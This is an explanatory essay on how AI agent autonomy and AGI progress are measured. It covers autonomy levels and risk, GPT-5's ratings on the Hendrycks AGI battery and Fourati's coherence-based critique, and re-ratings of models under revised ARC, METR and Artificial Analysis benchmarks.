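In 2026, Anthropic measured how much independence people give its agents. besthub.dev's *AI Agents*, a summary of that research and the Index, reports that programming dominates current use. Programmers can test an agent's work and undo its changes, so they may leave it alone for longer than people whose agents send payments or answer customers. Measurements drawn mainly from programming may therefore overstate how much independence people would give the same model for other work.

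Whether fully autonomous agents exist depends on the scale. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and tests, they are not yet in operation. DeepMind's table likewise lists no existing example at its top level. But Feng and colleagues had already put two research systems at Level 5, and the Index rates browser agents at Level 4 to 5. Level 5 on the user-role scale requires only that the agent work without the user, so a system can reach it without being especially good at anything.

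### Ability and risk

The obvious objection to autonomy levels is that they don't measure ability. A company can move its product from Level 1 to Level 4 by removing an approval button, without making the product any better at its work. If autonomy levels rose across the industry, the cause could be better models or only less cautious companies.

The objection is mostly right about measuring progress towards AGI, and Feng and colleagues would accept much of it, since they set out to separate autonomy from ability. It applies less to DeepMind's Level 5 and Chojecki's higher levels, which also require ability. Autonomy can also be indirect evidence of ability. If customers keep leaving an agent alone with important work after months of use, it is probably fairly reliable. But a level assigned from a product's documentation doesn't capture that evidence.

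Defenders of autonomy levels usually reply that the levels are meant for judging risk, which depends heavily on deployment. A chatbot that writes a harmful program does no damage until somebody runs it, while an agent can run the program itself. Morris and colleagues say that a system's interface, task, setting and user all substantially affect risk. The TrustX framework adopts the five user roles, with stricter governance at each higher level.

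Mitchell and colleagues make the strongest version of this claim, that risks to people grow as people give up control. They considered how increasing autonomy would affect 14 values, including safety, privacy and accuracy. They also recall a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were coming and people discovered the mistake by checking other warning systems. Their analysis draws on product descriptions, industry surveys and earlier research. They do not compare how often agents at different levels cause harm, so they give good reasons to expect more risk but do not show how much more. They also find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, although by their own analysis agents become more helpful at each level.

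Autonomy alone can be a poor guide to risk. Feng and colleagues describe a highly autonomous agent that runs unsupervised in the background but only does calculations, so it can hardly hurt anyone. They also compare a Level 5 agent that can earn money by itself with a Level 4 agent that needs a user to click "approve" first. A safety test that measured only what each agent achieved alone would rate the Level 4 agent safer, though the two differ by a single click. That click makes no practical difference if users approve everything without reading it.

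The reply therefore justifies looking at deployment, but a risk assessor also needs to know what the agent can do and what it has access to. This favours profiles like those of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel over a single autonomy level. The Index suggests that outsiders often lack the information to draw up such a profile. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that the browser agents, which had the highest autonomy, also had the most missing safety information, with 64% of the relevant entries blank, compared with 43% for chat agents. Only four of the 30 products had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

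Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates" for agents. A developer would submit an agent to an outside body, with evidence that it stays at or below a certain autonomy level. The body would run its own tests and certify a maximum level for that combination of model, instructions, tools and environment. If the developer later gave the agent a new tool or deployed it in a different environment, the certificate would lapse until the developer renewed it, even if the model had not changed.

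## August to October 2025: GPT-5 as a PhD-level expert and as 57% of AGI

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and Sam Altman compared it to an expert with a doctorate. Two months later, GPT-5 scored 57% on a test battery that uses a well-educated adult as its standard. The two ratings mostly cover different abilities, which is why a model likened to a PhD-level expert could fall so far short of a well-educated adult.

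### What OpenAI claimed at the launch

The day before GPT-5's release, Altman told journalists that the model "really feels like talking to a PhD-level expert in any topic", as Goldman reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet* (2025). According to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*, he said GPT-3 had felt like a high school student and GPT-4 like a college student.

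These are impressions from conversation, and they are hard to check because Altman named no tasks. "In any topic" also makes the claim stronger than it sounds, because no real person is an expert in every topic. Someone with a doctorate in chemistry is an expert in a small part of chemistry and may know very little law. OpenAI's second stage, as defined a year earlier, required only that a system solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate.

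OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), provides better evidence. Without tools, the model scored 94.6% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong school students. GPT-5 pro, a version that reasons for longer, scored 88.4% on the GPQA science questions, well above the human experts' 70%. The comparison with a doctorate seems reasonable for questions of this kind.

OpenAI also tested GPT-5 internally on professional tasks from more than 40 occupations, including law, logistics, sales and engineering. When it used reasoning, GPT-5 was "comparable to or better than experts in roughly half the cases".

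That does not quite mean that GPT-5 matched the experts, because "comparable" results count in its favour. If judges preferred the model's work in 30 of 100 cases, the expert's in 50 and neither in 20, the model would be comparable or better half the time but would still lose more often than it won. OpenAI did not give the split between wins and ties or describe the experts. On the other hand, each expert presumably worked only in their own occupation, while GPT-5 had to work in all of them.

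Semafor's *OpenAI debuts GPT-5 calling it major upgrade from previous models* reports that Altman was quick to deny that GPT-5 was AGI, citing its inability to learn continuously as one reason. In Axios' *ChatGPT unlocks its next level with OpenAI's major GPT-5 update* (2025), he says the ability to learn and improve independently is likely a key component of AGI.

The University of Edinburgh article *GPT-5 has AI just plateaued* overstated its case when it replied to the PhD comparison that the model still could not tell whether anything it said was accurate. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts, its older model o3 still answered confidently about the missing images 86.7% of the time, while GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. But noticing that a picture is missing is probably easier than noticing that a half-remembered fact is wrong, and GPT-5 scored zero on the battery's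 test of the latter.

### A battery based on human intelligence tests

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. Hendrycks's co-authors include Gary Marcus, who had disputed several earlier claims that AGI had arrived, and Kevin McGrew, a specialist in human intelligence testing.

They took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. The theory is based on more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test scores rise and fall together. For example, people who do well on one vocabulary test tend to do well on others, which suggests that the tests measure a common ability. The theory has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities such as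 induction at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests that psychologists give to one person at a time now follow it.

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten of the broad abilities for AI and made each worth 10 points, for a maximum score of 100%.

| Area | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history and culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Spelling, comprehension, composition and proofreading | 6 | 10 |
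| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new information and keeping it | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge quickly without inventing things | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
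| Auditory processing | Handling speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 58%, apparently because of an error in the working memory score. Its summary table lists 5 points for working memory, but the detailed table lists 2 for text, 0 for sound, 1 for images and 1 for combining them, which add up to 4. The project website of Hendrycks and colleagues gives the total as 57%.

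The table largely explains how GPT-5 could seem like an expert and still score 57%. It scored 36 out of 40 points (90%) in the first four areas, which are closest to what schools and universities teach and test, but only 21 out of 60 (35%) in the other six. A conversation with an expert mostly draws on the first four areas, as did much of OpenAI's evidence.

Extra expertise also adds no points on the battery. A model gets full marks for science if it is proficient in two of physics, chemistry and biology, and expertise in 40 more fields would not raise its score. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are measuring what well-educated individuals can often do, and they explicitly exclude the combined knowledge of all such people and specialised professional know-how. They also say the score does not directly predict automation. GPT-5 could therefore match experts in half of OpenAI's professional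 tasks and still score 57%, and the two results would be consistent.

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Mathematics and reasoning accounted for 13 of those points, and images and sound for another 10. The 2023 version of GPT-4 that the team rated could not process images or audio, so those 10 points came from adding new kinds of input and output to a text-only system.

### How the team ran the tests

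The battery is a list of tasks that anyone can give a model by hand. For many tasks, Hendrycks and colleagues also name an existing test and a pass mark. The 2 points for common sense require more than 85% on a test of everyday physical knowledge and more than 80% on one of everyday morality. For most subjects in science, social science and history, the standard is the top grade on an Advanced Placement exam, which American high school students take for university credit. A model earns all 3 points for writing if its essays get at least 4 out of 6 on a graduate admissions test.

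Induction, the ability to find the rule behind a pattern, is worth up to 4 points. The team tested it with two private sets of Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker works out which piece completes a grid of shapes. They presented the puzzles once as pictures and once in words, and compared the model with a human population each time. In each format, a result below the 50th percentile earns no points, one from the 50th to just below the 90th earns 1, and one at the 90th or above earns 2. GPT-5 received 2 of the 4 points.

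Testers also switch off internet search when testing for common sense and invented facts, but leave it on for questions about current affairs. The team ran GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, in which ChatGPT decides for each question whether to answer quickly or reason at length. But OpenAI had run its launch evaluations at the high reasoning setting, which it described as the upper bound of what a user might experience.

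Auto mode seems a fair choice because many people used the product that way. Forcing the model to reason at length might improve its results on hard problems but lower its speed scores. Picking the best mode for each test would give a higher total than using any one mode throughout.

Because most points depend on a pass mark, the total may not reflect large improvements. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 with reasoning was about 80% less likely than o3 to make a factual error on typical ChatGPT requests, with web search on. The battery requires an error rate below 5% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, with search off. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both missed that mark and received 0 of 4 points. A zero can therefore mean complete inability or a near miss, and readers can't tell which because Hendrycks and colleagues list the points but not the models' accuracy on the underlying tests.

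### The zero for storing memories

Long-term memory storage is the ability to learn something new and retain it. In a typical test, the model reads a 3,000-word story with several characters and interlocking plots. After the model has had 48 hours' worth of other experiences, the tester opens a new session and asks about the main events. Other tests involve matching faces to names, repeating a phone number, following a user's preferences a week later and redrawing a diagram. GPT-5 scored zero on all three parts of this area, which cover linking unrelated things, remembering the gist and repeating things exactly.

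A language model's knowledge is in its weights, the numbers that developers set during training, and these stay the same while people use it. Within one conversation, the model can also use its context window, the text it can take into account at once. A new session starts with an empty window, so the model can't use anything the user said the day before unless other software puts it back.

Developers do put it back, by feeding long documents into the context window or having the system search a store of earlier text. Hendrycks and colleagues call these methods "capability contortions", because they use one ability to make up for the lack of another. They say that long contexts take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and do not scale to work that needs weeks of accumulated experience. They also argue that searching a database is no substitute for a memory that keeps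 updating with experience. They suggest that a real solution might be a module that continually adjusts the model's weights.

This is a reasonable account of what was missing, and it agrees with Altman's remarks at the launch. The test rule is less clear. Testers must disable external tools, with internet search given as the example, but it is unclear whether Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, could use its notes file to answer questions about the story. The answer could change the score by up to 10 points, so it matters much more than the slip between 57% and 58%.

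Notes in a text file would not solve everything, because text is a poor way to remember a voice or a face, and two of the ten points are for links between words, sounds and pictures. Under DeepMind's 2023 paper, raters would judge what a system can do and ignore how it does it, which favours allowing the file. Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether a system has the ability people have, so they have some reason to be stricter.

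### Fourati's objection to averaging

The AGI score is an average across ten equally weighted areas. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objected that an average lets excellent results in some areas make up for complete failure in others. A system with full marks for reasoning and no memory could still appear half general. He argued that abilities depend on one another, in people and in complex machines, so the weakest one can limit the whole system.

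Hendrycks and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They compare intelligence to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts, and say that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total, whereas Fourati wanted the total itself to reflect the weakness.

His method uses the generalized mean, a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, *p*. For *n* scores from *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the formula is

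*M*ₚ = [(*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*]^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. It does not work when *p* is 0, so the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the scores, takes its place. When *p* is −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, which is *n* divided by the sum of 1/*s* over all the scores. The lower *p* is, the more a weak score pulls down the result. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the weakest score.

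Fourati thought the ordinary average too lenient and the weakest score too harsh, since a system could then improve in nine areas without its rating moving. Instead of choosing one value of *p*, he calculated the mean for every value from −1 to 1 and averaged the results:

Score = ½ ∫₋₁¹ *M*ₚ d*p*

This is the area under the curve of *M*ₚ, divided by the width of the interval, which is 2.

Suppose a battery has just two areas, and Heron scores 100% in one and 25% in the other.

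| *p* | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (100 + 25) / 2 | 62.5% |
| ½ | [(√100 + √25) / 2]² = 7.5² | 56.3% |
| 0 | √(100 × 25) | 50% |
| −½ | [(1/√100 + 1/√25) / 2]⁻² = 0.15⁻² | 44.4% |
| −1 | 2 / (1/100 + 1/25) | 40% |

Averaging each pair of neighbouring results gives 42.2, 47.2, 53.1 and 59.4. The average of those four numbers is an estimate of the area, which gives Heron a score of about 50%. A model that scored 62.5% in both domains would have the same ordinary average as Heron, but its score would stay at 62.5% because it has no weak domain to penalise.

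For the real models, Fourati used the published area scores, including the uncorrected 58% for GPT-5.

| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (*p* = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| *p* = ½ | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| *p* = −½ | 0% | 0% |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Area under the curve | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5 is still well ahead of GPT-4, but by 17 points instead of 31, and it no longer appears to be more than halfway to AGI. Using the corrected score for working memory would barely change the 24%.

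The 16% geometric mean in the table depends on how Fourati handles zeros. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, and any product that includes a zero is zero, so its geometric mean should be 0%. Fourati replaces zeros with one-millionth of full marks to keep the formula from breaking down. With one-thousandth instead, the geometric mean would be about 31%. The final score is less sensitive to this choice, falling only from 24% to about 22% as the replacement value approaches zero.

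### What the 24% depends on

Nearly all the difference between 58% and 24% comes from the memory score. Fourati tried raising it from 0% to 30% while leaving the other nine areas unchanged, and found that the result improved substantially. The score under his formula rises from 24% to about 55%, while the ordinary average rises only from 58% to 61%.

Someone who sees memory as the main obstacle to AGI may find that jump appropriate. But it means the measure is most sensitive to scores of zero, which are among the least certain on the battery because a zero can be a near miss. The unclear rule about notes also matters more as a result. If a tester accepted Heron's notes file and gave Heron 3 points for memory, Hendrycks and colleagues' total would rise by 3 points, while Fourati's could more than double.

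The measure also treats every area as essential. A deaf person with full marks in nine areas and zero in auditory processing would average 90%, but would score about 38% by Fourati's formula. Nobody would conclude that this person is far from having general intelligence. The objection to averaging is sound where an ability is a bottleneck, as memory probably is for long projects, but somebody has to show which of the ten abilities are bottlenecks.

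Fourati considers even 24% too generous, because each area score is a total of smaller scores. GPT-5 gets 7 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning even though it gets zero for one part, adaptation, which involves noticing that the rule of a card-sorting game has changed. When he combined the parts of each area with a geometric mean, the reasoning score fell from 70% to 19%, and the scores for hearing, vision and speed fell to nearly zero.

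The right level at which to apply a strict mean is unclear. Each area divides into narrower abilities, and those into tasks, so a strict enough mean applied at a low enough level would give nearly any system a score near zero.

Fourati supports his measure by noting that its results resemble scores on difficult reasoning tests. GPT-5 scored about 10% or 18% on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, which is closer to the 24% it gets on his measure than to its ordinary average of 58%. GPT-4 scored about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, close to the 7% it gets on his measure. This is weak evidence, since a percentage on one test has no fixed relation to a percentage on another. One could just as well choose GPQA, where GPT-5 pro scored 88.4%, and conclude that the ordinary average was too low.

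He also says that no single number, including his own, can fully capture general intelligence, and he recommends reporting his next to the ordinary average. Reporting both is helpful because a large gap between them means that the model has at least one very weak area, which readers can then find among the ten scores.

### Equal weights

Even for someone who accepts averaging, there is no obvious reason for speed to count as much as mathematics. Within the areas, transcribing speech is worth 4 points, the same as induction and four times as much as planning. GPT-5 got all 4 points for transcription, more than it got for deduction and planning together.

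Hendrycks and colleagues weighted all the abilities equally because they wanted to reward breadth and did not know which abilities matter most in a machine. Among people, scores on tests of on-the-spot reasoning strongly predict results on other mental tests, which might justify giving reasoning extra weight. The team notes that this may not hold for AI, so it gave reasoning the same 10 points as every other ability. It accepts that other weights could be reasonable and that the results depend on the weights chosen.

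Moderate changes to the weights have little effect on the score. Doubling the weight of memory storage to 20% and splitting the rest equally among the other abilities would lower GPT-5 from 57% to about 51%. Dropping hearing and speed would raise it to 60%. Only an extreme choice changes the score greatly, such as counting only knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, which gives 90%. The claim that GPT-5 had large gaps in 2025 therefore holds under most sensible weightings, though the exact score varies.

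### Human tests for machines

A more basic objection is that psychologists designed these tests for people and use facts about people to interpret the results. The ten areas exist because certain abilities vary together in human populations. An AI's abilities may group differently. In working memory, for example, GPT-5 has full marks for text and none for sound. For a language model, the division between text and other media may matter more than the one between memory and reasoning.

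Hendrycks and colleagues reply that people are the only existing example of general intelligence, so human abilities are the natural place to start. They count a good result on Raven's matrices only as evidence of abstract reasoning, though a psychologist might take the same result from a person as a sign of high overall intelligence. They also tell testers to reword questions or use similar new ones, in case a model has seen the originals in training.

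This answers the worry about interpreting a single test, but not the worry about the ten areas. If correlations found in people may not hold for AI, they can't justify dividing an AI's abilities into those areas. The better defence is that the areas make a useful checklist. For example, they include memory storage, which most AI tests in 2025 did not cover, and GPT-5's lack of it clearly limited what the model could do.

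Some items on the checklist are less convincing. In one test, the system has to draw as many circles as it can with a mouse in 30 seconds. Another concerns the Stroop effect, people's delay in naming the colour of a word that spells a different colour. The team says it left out physical skills because it wanted to measure the mind, but skill with a virtual mouse depends heavily on the software that connects the model to the screen. The battery also awards 3 points for producing images and short videos, which people can't do without tools. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this difference and say they included the task because turning abstract ideas into new images is an important part of general intelligence today.

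### The pass marks

A well-educated adult would almost certainly not get 100%. Full marks require competition-level algebra and geometry, university probability, multivariable calculus, and a result in the top tenth of the population on Raven's matrices. Many people with good degrees would fail several of these. The exam standard is also high, since the top grade often corresponds to the 80th percentile or better among students who chose the subject.

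Hendrycks and colleagues explain in their list of limitations that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all the tested areas, and that having a university degree is not enough. Most readers will take a different comparison group from the definition. The paper gives no total score for any actual person, so nobody can say whether a typical graduate would score 95% or 75%, or how far GPT-5 is from such a person. Testing a representative sample of adults, as DeepMind's 2026 framework proposes, would supply the missing figure.

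Other pass marks create odd jumps in the score. A system gets 2 points for visual perception if it is proficient at one to four of five tasks, and 4 points if it is proficient at all five. For visual reasoning, it gets both available points if it scores above 80% on each of five tests, including one on reading clock faces, and otherwise gets none. GPT-5 got none, although OpenAI reported record results for it that year on questions that combine text and images.

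The team admits that its instructions vary in precision and that different graders could arrive at different totals. It considers this acceptable because readers can judge whether a grader was reasonable. It also sees an advantage in having no fixed set of questions, since graders can switch to a better test when models get too good at one, so the definition should last longer than an ordinary benchmark. However, scores from 2025 and 2027 may rest on different tests, which makes it harder to measure progress between them.

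### Whether later models have a score

The project website of Hendrycks and colleagues gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it has no official score for GPT-6 Astra or any other 2026 model. Anyone may grade a system with the published instructions, so unofficial totals are possible, but readers should check who graded the system and whether the tester allowed saved notes.

Fourati applied his formula to four other models from 2025: GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. He used 17 benchmarks from a Google DeepMind report, covering subjects such as mathematics, programming and long documents. The results are not comparable with GPT-5's 24% because these benchmarks leave out much of the original test battery. He writes that such collections of tests still need to cover more abilities, including continual learning and memory formation.

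## 2025 and 2026: How older models were rated again under new tests and revised schemes

Graders using the battery of Hendrycks and colleagues may switch to a better test when an old one becomes too easy for models, so a model's score could change even if the model doesn't. This has already happened on other scales. GPT-5's score on one index fell from 68 to 35 within about a year of its release. Its score on a measure of how long a task a model can handle rose by 55%.

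A re-rating is a new rating of a released model after the test, the scheme or the testing method changes. Raters may use a harder test, recalculate an index, find a better way to run the model, redefine success, or compare the model with different people. Only some of these changes make a standard harder to meet, though critics sometimes call all of them moving the threshold.

### o3 on a harder test

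ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, three months after the preview of o3 scored up to 87.5% on the first test. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the new puzzles have the same format as the old ones but are harder because the solver more often has to work out what a symbol stands for or combine several rules.

In April, ARC Prize ran the released version of o3 on both tests.

| Released o3 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
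|---|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort | 41% | 1.9% |
| Medium reasoning effort | 53% | 2.9% |

o3's scores of 88% and 3% come from different versions of the model and different tests, so comparing them directly is misleading. The released version scored 53% on the older test and 2.9% on the harder one at the same setting, so the harder test accounts for that drop. The gap between the preview's scores and 53% comes from differences between the two versions. One difference is that OpenAI had not trained the released version directly on the puzzles. Nobody has separated the effects of these differences.

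ARC Prize also tried the high reasoning setting, but the model answered only 37 of the 100 older puzzles before failing or running out of time. It got 82% of those right. Counting the missing answers as wrong would give about 30%. ARC Prize published neither figure on its leaderboard, because the model tended to return answers to easier puzzles first. For the medium setting, ARC Prize counted the seven missing answers as wrong. Leaving them out would raise that score from 53% to 57%.

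The same model could solve about half of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and almost none of the newer ARC-AGI-2 ones, so the second result did not invalidate the first. The harder test was less informative about the models of that spring. At medium effort, o3 beat the smaller o4-mini by about 11 points on ARC-AGI-1 but by less than one point on ARC-AGI-2, where both scored close to zero.

### METR's revised time horizons

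METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, rates models by their time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. It does not measure how long the model itself can work. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity.

METR runs a model several times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time *t*, the predicted chance of success is

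*p* = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^β]

Here *h* is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and β is 1. Its predicted success rate is 80% on a half-hour task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) replaced the original set of 170 tasks with one of 228. It included new estimates for 14 of the 33 models METR had already rated. Some of the others were no longer available, and some would have needed major changes to the software that ran them.

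| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

GPT-5's horizon was about 26 times as long as the original GPT-4's on the old tasks and about 61 times as long on the new ones. The estimated time for the leading models' horizon to double since 2023 also fell, from 165 days to 131.

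METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance. It fixed or dropped tasks with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes, and more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours. But it had no strict rule for choosing tasks, and it thinks the new set probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty, which would mean the old and revised figures measure slightly different quantities under the same name.

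Most of the new estimates lie within the margins of error of the old ones. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 is an exception, with a new estimate of 3.6 minutes against an old lower bound of 4.0. This agreement is less reassuring because the old and new sets of tasks overlap heavily. The margins allow for drawing an entirely new set, so the estimates should be closer together than the margins suggest.

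In March 2026, METR found a mistake in its software, which had included a penalty that made every curve slightly too flat (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). A strong model succeeds at most tasks, so a flatter curve extends further before it drops to 50%, which lengthens the horizon. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older ones less.

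Even with the correct software, better results can lower a model's horizon. When METR altered the results of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from about 12 hours to 9. With no failures on easy tasks, the curve could be steeper and fall to 50% success at a shorter task length. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, lowered the same model's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because it had done so well on a handful of AI research tasks.

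This uncertainty matters most near the end of the scale. By early 2026, METR's tasks were close to saturation, the point at which top systems score so high on a test that it no longer separates them. In May, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. One explanation on the same page still used about 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes) as GPT-5's horizon, close to the old estimate of 138 minutes and well below the revised 214.

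### Two ways to maintain an index

Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, combines several tests into an index with a maximum of 100. Its *GPT-5 Benchmarks and Analysis* (August 2025) gave GPT-5 a score of 68 at its high reasoning setting, the highest of any model at the time. Its Japanese comparison page, *GPT-5 (high)とo3*, gives the same model at the same setting 35 on the version of the index introduced in June 2026. o3, which had scored about the same as GPT-5 at medium effort in 2025, has an estimated score of 30 on the new version.

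The two versions test quite different things. The 2025 version had eight tests, covering knowledge, science, mathematics, programming, following instructions and reading long documents. Only four of them remained by June 2026, and together they made up 32% of the score. According to the weights published by Artificial Analysis (2026), half of the new score came from three tests of multi-step work, such as professional assignments or command-line tasks, which the 2025 version did not include.

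Much of the drop dates from an earlier revision in January 2026. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that this revision lowered the top models' scores from 73 to 50 or below, and that Artificial Analysis wanted to leave room for future improvement.

These revisions can make a newer model look worse than an older one. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at 63. In September, after two more revisions, it listed GPT-6 Astra at only 53, but Opus 5 had fallen to 51 on the same version. Raschka warns in *AA Intelligence Index* that score differences between versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models, so he records the date and version with each score.

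Replacing the tests changed scores much more than regrading the answers did. In the August revision, Artificial Analysis kept the same set of tests, updated one of them, and replaced the AI models that grade answers on three others. Most scores moved by less than a point, and the largest change was 2.7 points.

Epoch AI, a research group, designed its index to avoid such jumps. The index uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the method estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. Because the method accounts for difficulty, a low score on a hard new test need not lower a model's rating as it would lower a simple average.

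Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at medium effort, at 150, because two fixed points are enough to define an interval scale. Epoch AI planned to try to keep those values as it added tests.

Because Epoch's scale fixes GPT-5 at 150, new evidence about GPT-5 changes other models' scores instead. Suppose the method first estimates the abilities of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the imaginary model Heron and GPT-5 at 1.0, 2.5 and 3.0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130, so Heron, three-quarters of the way from it to GPT-5, gets 145. If new tests then lower the estimate for GPT-5 to 2.8 and leave the other two unchanged, GPT-5 stays at 150 while Heron rises to about 147, because the gap between the fixed points has shrunk. Epoch's scale is better for comparisons over time, but someone looking up GPT-5 would not see that the evidence about it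 had changed.

### Running the same model differently

METR also switched its testing software from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. It ran o3 with both systems on both sets of tasks, so the effects of the two changes can be partly separated.

| o3's horizon | With Vivaria | With Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
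| Revised tasks | 116 minutes | 119 minutes |

On the original tasks, METR's estimate for o3 fell by 16 minutes solely because METR switched from Vivaria to other software to run the model. METR found that o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better with Vivaria, and suspects that its instructions and tools happened to elicit slightly better performance from them. With the same switch, the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes, although that difference may be due to chance. On the revised tasks, the choice of software hardly mattered for o3, so the new tasks explain most of the rise in its official estimate from 94 to 121 minutes.

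A model's settings can matter more than its harness. When Artificial Analysis tested GPT-5 at launch, the model scored 44 at minimal reasoning effort, 64 at low, 67 at medium and 68 at high. Most of the gain came from letting the model reason at all. High effort used 23 times as many tokens as minimal effort.

If a rater wants to know what a model can do, a higher score from a better harness corrects an earlier underestimate. METR tries to find a suitable harness for each model before the main test, using a separate, smaller set of tasks so that the harness is not tuned to the test itself. But a newer model may benefit from methods that did not exist when METR rated an older one, and part of the difference between their scores would then come from the harnesses.

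### The 2025 revision of "Levels of AGI"

A change of definition can also alter a rating without new testing. When Fourati applied a stricter average to published results, GPT-5's score fell from 58% to 24%. Google DeepMind's definitions have changed too, but nobody has used the new ones to re-rate a model.

Morris and colleagues revised "Levels of AGI" in September 2025 and renamed its fourth level from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional". They kept the examples from the earlier versions, the remark that their assessment of language models dates from September 2023, and the "not yet achieved" entry for "Competent AGI".

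The revised paper does not assess o1, o3 or GPT-5, all of which OpenAI had released by September 2025. The rating "not yet achieved" may still have been right. GPT-5 lacks lasting memory, which would be a good reason to keep the rating, since the paper treats the ability to learn new skills as essential to generality. But the paper does not make that argument, and a reader who sees only the revision date could easily mistake a rating of 2023 models for a rating of GPT-5.

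### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind, again including Morris and Legg, proposed a different way to measure progress, which divides intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

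Testers would first give a system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The system should not have seen the tasks before, and an outside party should check both the tasks and the results. A large sample of people would then do the same tasks under the same conditions. For each faculty, the testers would work out what share of the sample the system outperforms. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, with no overall level.

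Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles. A system below the human median on at least one faculty would probably struggle with some real-world work. A system above the median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions. They do not specify a profile that would qualify a system as AGI.

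This standard is easier to meet than the 2023 levels in one way and harder in another. It compares systems with a sample representing adults with at least an upper secondary education, rather than with people skilled at each task. Most of these adults have never drafted a contract, for example, so the median at that task is much easier to beat. But the 2023 levels require a system to do well on most tasks, while Burnell and colleagues say that falling behind people on even one faculty would show that a system lacks the generality of human intelligence.

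Being above the median on all ten faculties is also harder than being average. If the faculties were unrelated, only 1 person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. They are surely related, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, the figure would be only about 1 in 11. Burnell and colleagues describe such a system as matching at least half of the sample, which is true for each faculty separately, but the system would be more consistently able than the great majority of people in the sample.

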